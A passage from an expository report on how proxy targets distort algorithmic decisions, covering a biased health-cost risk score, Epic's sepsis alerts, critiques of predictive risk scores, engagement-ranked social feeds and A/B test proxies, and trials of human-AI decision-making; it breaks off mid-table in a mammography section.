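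This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Even a modest difference in spending has a large effect at the top of a ranking. If one group in the earlier calculation had the same needs as everyone else but spent 0.3 standard deviations less, only 0.43% of that group would pass the cut-off for the top 1%. Those who passed would have an average need 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.6 for the other selected patients.

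To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target. The table shows what share of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest predictions.

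| Target | All costs | Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a developer could easily have defended any of them, but the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper, argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure. A check against later costs would have done so, but comparing the score with recorded illness, separately for each group, was enough to expose the problem.

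Doctors' judgement corrected little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patient records and found the same bias. It and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84%. They planned to include an improved measure in a later version. The 84% reduction comes from a prototype tested on stored data, so it doesn't establish how well the score works in hospitals today.

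### Sepsis alerts and doctors' suspicions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, whose software holds the records of many American hospitals, sells a model that warns of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, the model caught 33% of cases in the test, and only 12% of its positive predictions were correct.

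Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based only on billing codes, was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The poor result wasn't limited to one hospital, since *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

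A warning also has to arrive before doctors recognize the problem themselves. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this by discarding the model's later predictions. Their sample had 77,582 patients, 3,766 of whom developed sepsis, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*.

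| Predictions that counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 |

The top figure and the blood culture figure come from HealthITAnalytics, which describes them as percentages of patients flagged correctly. They are probably AUCs, because its 62% figure for the period before patients met the criteria is the AUC that 2 Minute Medicine reports.

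An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's data reflected doctors' own suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders can score well without giving them new information. The falling AUC alone doesn't prove this explanation, because early prediction is harder anyway. But *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also found a median warning time of zero minutes in two emergency departments.

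Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a more flexible model that each health system can train on its own patients, and it predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition, instead of by billing codes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the comparison included only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Among patients it correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the health system.

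The new version is better, but most of its alerts are still false alarms. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. Hospitals have also been slow to switch. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The new target also has a gap, because under Sepsis-3 a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis every doctor missed is therefore labeled as not having sepsis, although an alert would be most valuable for that patient. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, which automated definitions of sepsis share.

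Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the model's performance depends on the definition of sepsis. They ran the new version without showing doctors the scores during 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts.

| Definition | Main use | Share with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
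| Sepsis-3 | Research and model training | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Even an AUC of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because about two-thirds of the sample went home from the emergency department. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, so they were easy to rank below patients who did. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order, a larger drop than at the four other health systems. Precision was higher for these predictions, which suggests that they covered a sicker group of patients, so the drop may not mean that the model relied on doctors' decisions.

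The model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count its predictions. It produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a study can judge either each patient's highest score or every score separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version by patient but 0.62 by prediction. The lower figure better reflects the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on a particular alert.

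### The case against predicting individuals' futures

Wang and colleagues think such failures are typical of predictive optimisation, their term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. Their main example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Crime isn't directly observable, so developers of such scores use arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol. A model that predicts arrests perfectly can still overstate the risk of people from heavily policed neighbourhoods.

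They add six other objections:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student who is likely to drop out because of a move to another city won't benefit from tutoring, and a higher bail amount can itself make reoffending more likely.
- The people in the training data differ from those the model is used on. In some places that used one bail score, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detained too many people.
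- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS with 137.
- If groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score can't give them equal rates of false alarms.
- Proper appeals would use up much of the money that automation saves.
- People game the score, for example by opening credit cards they don't need.

To test the argument, Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible applications and examined eight, which they chose for their importance. They found concrete or partial evidence of every objection in every case. The exercise can't show how common or serious the problems are, because of how they chose the cases and because the partial evidence is often research on a similar tool or their own reasoning. They concluded that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify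 them before use. The abstract of the 2024 journal version says instead that the concerns cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms".

A risk score fails on its own terms when it falls short of its developers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A court choosing a bail policy also needs to know whether the alternative is better. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased. A judge setting bail can't observe future crimes either, and has to guess from proxies such as the charge and the defendant's record.

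In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors compared New York City judges' bail decisions with a model's predictions. In their simulations, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could reduce crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without increasing crime. This is a strong argument against simply returning the decision to judges. But the comparison rates judges on recorded outcomes, such as missed court dates, and judges may reasonably care about other things, such as whether a defendant has children to look after.

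Wang and colleagues suggest several alternatives to risk scores besides relying on judges: simple published rules, partial lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, and removing the need for a prediction, for example by helping defendants get to court. They concede that lotteries may be unsuitable for bail. Requiring developers to justify a high-stakes score seems right, since they have the data and the public usually doesn't. The stronger claim that all such scores are illegitimate by default depends on comparing them with these alternatives, which the eight case studies don't do. Obermeyer and colleagues' results suggest that a mismatch between the target and the goal can sometimes be largely corrected, even if some mismatch always remains.

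### What an audit can show without a trial

Auditors can show that a score ranks people differently than other records of the goal would, which groups this disadvantages, and who would be selected with a different target. They can't tell from this whether the newly selected people would benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs gain the most from care management. If they don't, need is itself only a proxy for benefit. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) distinguish prediction problems from intervention problems like this one, where the aim is to change what happens.

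Missing outcomes are another obstacle. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and his co-authors addressed this by using differences in judges' leniency. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the model to choose additional people to jail from that group, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. This method works only if judges receive similar cases, and it provides little evidence about defendants whom even lenient judges jail.

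A score in use can also change the records that auditors check it against. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. If it leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who didn't need them, it may count as a success. At the four health systems that tested Epic's new version, the rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests that any such effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores, but this also kept them from observing whether doctors would have acted on the scores or whether patients would have done better.

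Audits are therefore better at ruling a tool out than at proving that it helps. A sepsis model that can't identify patients before treatment begins gives little early warning, so a hospital can reject it without a randomised trial. If a model does give several hours' warning, only a comparison of patients treated with and without it can show whether the warning saves lives.

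## Recommender systems: what people click and what they say they want

Hospitals seldom run randomized trials of risk scores, but large online platforms run randomized experiments all the time. In an A/B test, a platform shows two versions of its product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. The platform can easily count clicks and minutes spent, but it has far less information about whether users were glad to have spent the time.

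### How predicted clicks become a feed

A recommender system picks and orders the posts, videos or products that a person sees. On social media, it usually does this by predicting how the person will react to each one. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten reactions, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). The paper also cites a 2021 report that TikTok predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

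A simple way to combine such predictions is a weighted sum. Suppose a platform gives a like 1 point and a reply 10 points. A post with a 30% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. A post with a 1% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply scores 0.01 + 0.50 = 0.51, so it ranks higher in the feed, although the user is far less likely to give it a like.

This approach, engagement optimisation, treats engagement as a revealed preference. Developers assume that people who watch a video or reply to a post wanted to see it. One advantage is that users supply the data constantly and without effort. Economists have also tended to trust choices more than statements, partly because people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear. In Twitter's A/B tests, people spent more time on the platform when it ranked tweets by predicted engagement than when it showed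 the newest first.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* reports that in early 2023 the ranking cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88% and raised that of most retweeted tweets by about 75%. The researchers measured engagement weeks after the tweets were posted, so the figures relate visibility to later engagement, not to the engagement data the system had when it ranked each tweet.

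### When longer sessions leave users worse off

Kleinberg and colleagues used their model of a user with an impulsive side and a reflective one to work out when engagement is a good guide to what the user wants. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective side.
- W is what the same time would be worth away from the platform.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective side still wants more.
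- p is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive side, so that the user goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. In the first, the reflective side is still interested. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and the user gains v − W from each. In the second, the reflective side has had enough, but the user keeps watching for as long as the videos appeal to the impulsive side. This part lasts p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each one costs the user W. Therefore

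average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective side decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the net benefit is zero or positive. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1.

| Content | Videos per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 5/6) | 10 | 5 |
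| Even more moreish (q = 0.8, p = 10/11) | 15 | 0 |

Two of these changes double the length of the session, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it. A platform that observes only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the videos more moreish, sessions get longer until the net benefit falls to zero and the user quits. Engagement is therefore highest when the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

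Moreish videos aren't always bad for the user, since a video that is hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of each video rises steadily from 3 towards 3.8 as p rises from 0 towards 1. With q at 0.8, the user does best when p is 0.5, watching 6 videos for a net benefit of 11. But engagement is still highest where the net benefit reaches zero, at nearly 19 videos.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. The second can happen without any impulsive viewing. For example, if each part of a tutorial takes up time worth 1, someone with a dripping tap gets a net benefit of 8 from a two-part tutorial worth 5 per part, but only 5 from a ten-part tutorial worth 1.5 per part. If none of the content is very moreish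 and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly the best that a platform can do for its users. Kleinberg and colleagues compare maximising engagement to refilling any bowl that party guests empty, which works well for salad but not for potato chips.

The model may understate the harm, because it assumes that people correctly estimate how much they gain from a typical visit. Someone who overestimates that gain could keep returning for visits that leave them worse off. The model also leaves out what real platforms can observe besides session length, such as whether people return. In the model, a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session, because the user's reflective side decides whether to return. But users return whether their net benefit is 1 or 10, so return visits don't show how much they gain.

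### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each participant's personalised feed and hid them from the participant. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

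Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but this may be because people follow emotional accounts. Comparing each personalised feed with the same person's chronological feed largely rules out this explanation. The table gives the differences measured in standard deviations, where researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Rating by the user | Personalised feed compared with chronological |
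|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

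Milli and colleagues expected the personalised feed to make readers happier and less angry, because they thought platforms bring people back by making them feel good. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The last two rows are the most direct evidence of a gap between engagement and stated preferences. The gap is clear in politics, where users wanted the tweets the system chose less than the newest ones from accounts they followed. Overall, users liked the personalised selection very slightly better, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking fails people in general.

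The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. They also reported how they felt just after each tweet, and those feelings may fade. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on hostility between political groups. But the algorithm also influences a chronological feed, because over time people follow accounts that it shows them, and authors may write more of what it promotes. The comparison could therefore understate the algorithm's total effect.

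### Ranking by what users say they want

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues used the ratings to build a third feed. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets a person had rated as 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed were happier, less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's feed.

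As a side effect, the new feed showed readers fewer tweets from the other political side, which almost entirely explains why partisanship fell. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between the new feed and Twitter's. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers didn't see more tweets from their own side.

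The test favored stated preferences by using each person's actual ratings, whereas a platform would have to predict ratings for posts the person hadn't seen. It also put stated preferences at a disadvantage, because Twitter had picked about half of the tweets for engagement, which may have left few polite tweets from the other side to choose from. A larger pool might not remove the side effect, though, since people may sincerely prefer to hear from their own side. In that case, a feed could serve its users' stated preferences and still be bad for political debate.

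Kim and colleagues found a more hopeful result on political variety among the 20 young adults they studied. In a survey, participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, which the researchers identified mainly from a news-rating service, but didn't engage with them more. Part of this gap comes from the screening, which kept only people who had engaged with a low-quality post and then gave that kind of post at most one coin.

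In interviews, the same people built a feed from 15 posts for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Their feeds favoured trustworthy sources and had about as much political variety as a feed ranked by engagement, but resembled that feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. However, the researchers had deliberately balanced the 15 posts, and people may choose more virtuously for someone else in front of an interviewer than they would for themselves in private.

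Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, and asking people what they value doesn't help much if they can't recognise it in a post.

### Survey answers in a live ranking system

Many platforms survey users about individual posts and offer buttons such as "Show less". At a workshop described by Milli and colleagues, experts from seven platforms agreed that using these surveys in ranking can improve user retention. Ranking still relies mainly on engagement because survey answers are rare and therefore hard to predict.

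*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta dealt with this problem on a large video platform. A survey shown after randomly chosen recommendations asked people how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and weighted them to allow for differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. They then trained a model to predict, mostly from records of behaviour, whether a user would answer "likely" or "very likely" for any video. Through these predictions, a few thousand answers per country could influence the ranking of every video.

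If r is the predicted chance of a favourable answer, the new ranking score is

- the old score plus a fixed bonus if r is above 0.76
- the old score minus a penalty proportional to 0.38 − r if r is below 0.38
- the old score otherwise

A video with r = 0.5 therefore keeps its place unless other videos move past it. The engagement-based score still mostly determines the ranking, and the survey model adjusts that score only when confidence in its prediction is fairly high.

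In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. People skipped 0.19% fewer videos, reported 1.4% less content and marked 2.6% fewer videos as "not interested". The effect on sessions is very small and only just statistically significant. The falls in reports and "not interested" marks are larger and provide better evidence that people disliked fewer of the videos they saw.

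Meta still measured success by retention and chose its survey question on that basis. It also tried asking "Was this video worth your time?", which is closer to the user's own interest. Those answers didn't significantly improve a model that predicted whether people would return the next day, whereas the answers about returning raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. That is a good reason to prefer the question about returning if the aim is to bring people back, but it also suggests that finding a video worth watching is different from coming back the next day. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-term benefits to users.

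Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when engagement can be trusted, which requires far fewer answers than using surveys to rank every post. A platform could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. In the model, if satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. If they meant to watch 5 videos and watched 10, the extra 5 measure how moreish the content is. But the platform shouldn't simply minimise unwanted viewing, because unwanted viewing is also zero when people never open the app.

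Surveys can mislead too. People may give answers that make them look thoughtful, or may tire of the questions, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Clicks avoid these problems but record impulses along with considered choices. Because the two sources err in different ways, each can be used to check the other. A platform has a much better reason to keep a change that raises both viewing time and later satisfaction than a change that raises only one of them.

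### Letting users choose the algorithm

Another proposal is to let people pick their own recommender system, so that a bad one would lose users. This works only if people can tell which one serves them better. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether they can with 284 online participants, using lotteries instead of products because a lottery's value to each person is easier to calculate.

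Schleef first measured each participant's attitude to risk. Participants then used two algorithms for ten rounds each, knowing them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". In each round, they chose from a list of ten lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for the platform to provide.

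For risk-neutral people, the biased algorithm lowered the expected payout of the chosen lottery by an estimated $0.70, from about $6. Participants partly adapted to the algorithm, choosing the top lottery in 21% of rounds, compared with 45% under the better algorithm.

They then received $1, which they could spend to raise their chance of getting either algorithm for ten more rounds. On average they paid $0.14 towards the better one. But the amount hardly depended on how much it would help them, and strongly risk-seeking people paid the most, although they had relatively little to gain. Schleef had also set the price so high that no one could expect to earn back what they spent. Nor did people decide any faster with the better algorithm. The payments therefore reflect a vague preference for the better algorithm more than an understanding of its worth.

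Twenty rounds is little experience compared with years of using a feed, and a platform could tell people what each algorithm aims for, which Schleef didn't do. But lotteries with stated odds are easier to judge than videos or news. People who can't put a value on a better ranking of lotteries may find it even harder to value a better-ranked feed, because they never see the posts the system left out.

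### Short-term proxies in A/B tests

Even a firm that cares only about its own long-term success has trouble measuring it. Firms often use the term "north star" for the outcome they ultimately want to improve, such as a customer's spending over several years or whether subscribers stay. Most changes to a recommender system affect such outcomes too slowly or too little for a short A/B test to detect, so firms judge the changes by a proxy that responds faster, such as clicks.

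One common way to choose a proxy is to search past experiments for the metric on which effects best matched those on the north star metric. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) examined this method using 262 experiments and 69 candidate proxies at the online retailer Zalando. The north star metric was so noisy that only about a tenth of the variation in the measured effects on it came from real differences between experiments.

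The method can also be misled by chance differences between the groups in an experiment. If one group happens to contain keener shoppers, both its clicks and its spending will be higher, even if the new design had no effect. Researchers at several firms have developed ways to subtract this shared error, but Provenzano found that doing so can make the choice of proxy worse, because metrics with a larger shared error also tended to be better proxies.

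For example, suppose that proxy A has a true covariance with the north star of 1.0 and a shared error of 1.0, while proxy B has a true covariance of 0.8 and a shared error of 0.4. (Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together.) The observed covariances average 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B, a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared error gives the correct values, 1.0 and 0.8, but it shrinks the gap to 0.2 without reducing the noise. The firm would need 16 times as many experiments to identify A as the better proxy with the same reliability.

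In simulations based on Zalando's records, the uncorrected method ranked two candidate proxies correctly 82% of the time. The rate was 64% with the most aggressive correction and 85% with a mild one that left the shared error in place. Tests on real experiments that Provenzano had set aside showed the same pattern, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant. A firm with hundreds of past experiments can therefore still easily pick the wrong proxy.

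When an experiment measures both the proxy and the north star, the firm doesn't have to rely on only one. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, describes a method used at Netflix, which decides by a weighted average:

blended effect = a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the north star)

The firm launches a change if the blended effect is significantly above zero. Chou chooses the weight a that maximizes the expected improvement in the north star under this rule. The proxy gets more weight when past experiments show that true effects on it closely follow those on the north star. It gets less weight in larger experiments, because they can measure the north star well enough on their own.

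Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 new versions, using "clicks" as the proxy and "plays" as the north star. About 60% of the versions had a statistically significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. At the typical size of 5 million users per group, the best weights were 52% on clicks and 48% on plays. Below about 2 million users, all the weight went on clicks, and at 25 million about 90% went on plays. Chou estimated that the blend did better than either metric alone at every size, and that clicks alone did better than plays alone.

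Large experiments don't make a proxy safe. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the north star. A firm that looked only at the proxy usually launched more of these changes as its experiments grew, because a larger test is better at detecting an effect on clicks, whether or not that effect matters. Blending reduces this danger, but the weights come from past experiments and, by Goodhart's law, the link between clicks and plays could weaken once teams design for clicks.

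Netflix's main metric in these tests is also a form of engagement. Chou values plays because they are more closely tied to long-term engagement than clicks are. The method therefore helps a firm pursue its own goal with less noise, but an evening of plays that the viewer regrets still counts as a success.

A/B tests can also miss what happens after they end, because recommender systems keep learning from what people do. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. For randomly chosen users, the platform gave a ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. to videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

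Luo and colleagues attribute this to how the system learned. It had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have watched. When the campaign led them to watch some, the system recommended more. Luo and colleagues describe the result both as a campaign that backfired and as a correction that matched people with videos they liked. Usage records aren't enough to determine which description is fairer to the users, because they don't show whether people were glad to have stayed up.

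## Trials of decision-support tools with human decision-makers

A recommender system uses its own predictions to order a feed, but a risk score or forecast has an effect only if a doctor, judge or teacher does something different because of it. That person may ignore the prediction, follow it when it is wrong, or already know the information it provides.

Suppose a tool correctly flags 100 ill patients, and doctors would have treated 80 of them without it. Only the other 20 can benefit from the tool, and if doctors act on half of those flags, 10 patients benefit. Net benefit is calculated as if doctors followed every flag and would otherwise treat no one, so it counts all 100. To find the actual number, researchers have to compare the decisions doctors make with and without the tool.

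### Whether people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, with an AI system's help, and how well the system did alone. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

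When people alone performed better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, improving on people alone by 0.46. When the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That judgement is demanding. Suppose a doctor and an AI each diagnose 100 patients. Both are right about 60 and both are wrong about 10. Only the AI is right about 20 and only the doctor about 10, so the AI scores 80 and the doctor 70. If the doctor has the final say, the pair will beat the AI only if the doctor settles more than two-thirds of the 30 disagreements correctly. Settling them by coin toss would give 75 correct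 diagnoses on average, and always deferring to the AI would give 80. If the doctor were the one who scored 80, they could match the better of the two by sticking to their own diagnoses, which probably comes more naturally than deferring.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In those experiments, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

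The same researchers have since built an automated review that uses AI agents to find and summarise new experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results up to October 2026, from 420 papers on generative AI. As in the earlier review, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. Splitting the task between people and AI was associated with better results, and so were explanations from the AI, which had made no significant difference in the earlier review. These associations are exploratory, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

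The update excludes simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about risk scores. Fewer than a tenth of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but anyone deciding whether to keep a person in charge also needs to know how the AI would have done alone. But for a hospital that must by law leave the decision to a doctor, the relevant comparison is with doctors alone.

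### Experiments with a defined best decision

Researchers often attribute disappointing results to people relying on AI too much or too little. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that an experiment can support this conclusion only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. The best decision here is the one with the highest expected score given what participants knew, whatever the outcome.

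In one example experiment, people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed, and they receive or lose money depending on the result.

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

With these payments, booking is better when the chance of delay is below about 36%. Someone who books at a 30% chance of delay and is then delayed has lost a dollar through bad luck, but the decision was correct and should not be counted as an error.

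Participants also need to know how common delays are. Suppose they see predictions from a model that correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of on-time flights. If 30% of flights are delayed, a prediction of delay means a 63% chance of one, and they shouldn't book. If only 10% are delayed, the same prediction means a 31% chance, and they should book. A participant who doesn't know which case applies can't tell whether following the model is sensible or overreliance.

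Defining the best decision also gives researchers a realistic standard for comparison. When 30% of flights are delayed, a person who decides perfectly earns an average of $0.05 per flight without the model and about $0.34 with it. Knowing every delay in advance would raise the average to $0.59, so scoring people against the actual outcomes holds them to a standard that nobody with their information could reach. Someone who earns $0.25 with the model has gained about two-thirds of what it could add.

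Hullman and colleagues divide the shortfall into four parts. People may start with a wrong estimate of how common delays are, misread the prediction, combine the prediction with their estimate badly, or choose badly given what they then believe. These errors need different remedies. A clearer chart might help people who misread the prediction, but not people who understand it and forget that a delay costs more than a missed booking. Researchers can begin to separate the causes by asking participants to estimate the probability of delay as well as make a choice.

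Few experiments met the standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, and three more did so in some conditions. Only seven used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to judge them. Fourteen paid participants a flat amount, which gave them no reason to treat one kind of error as worse than another.

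These studies are several years old, and practice may have improved. The criticism also leaves part of their evidence intact. If an experimenter randomly gives some participants an AI's advice and they are right more often than the others, the advice caused the improvement, but this doesn't show that the others decided badly. The criticism therefore weakens the averages in the 2024 review less than it weakens the explanations based on too much or too little trust.

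Even a well-defined laboratory task differs from the real decision. Hullman and colleagues point out that a real traveller may study a flight closely because of an important event at the destination, and a 50-cent payment doesn't reproduce that motivation. Field trials have real stakes, but researchers usually can't say what the best decision would have been, so they have to choose an outcome to measure, called the endpoint.

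### What a mammography trial counted

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish breast cancer screening trial in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two ways of having their mammograms read. In the standard way, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

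The main endpoint was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. They are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The table combines the trial's rates with the counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Standard reading |
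|---|---|---|
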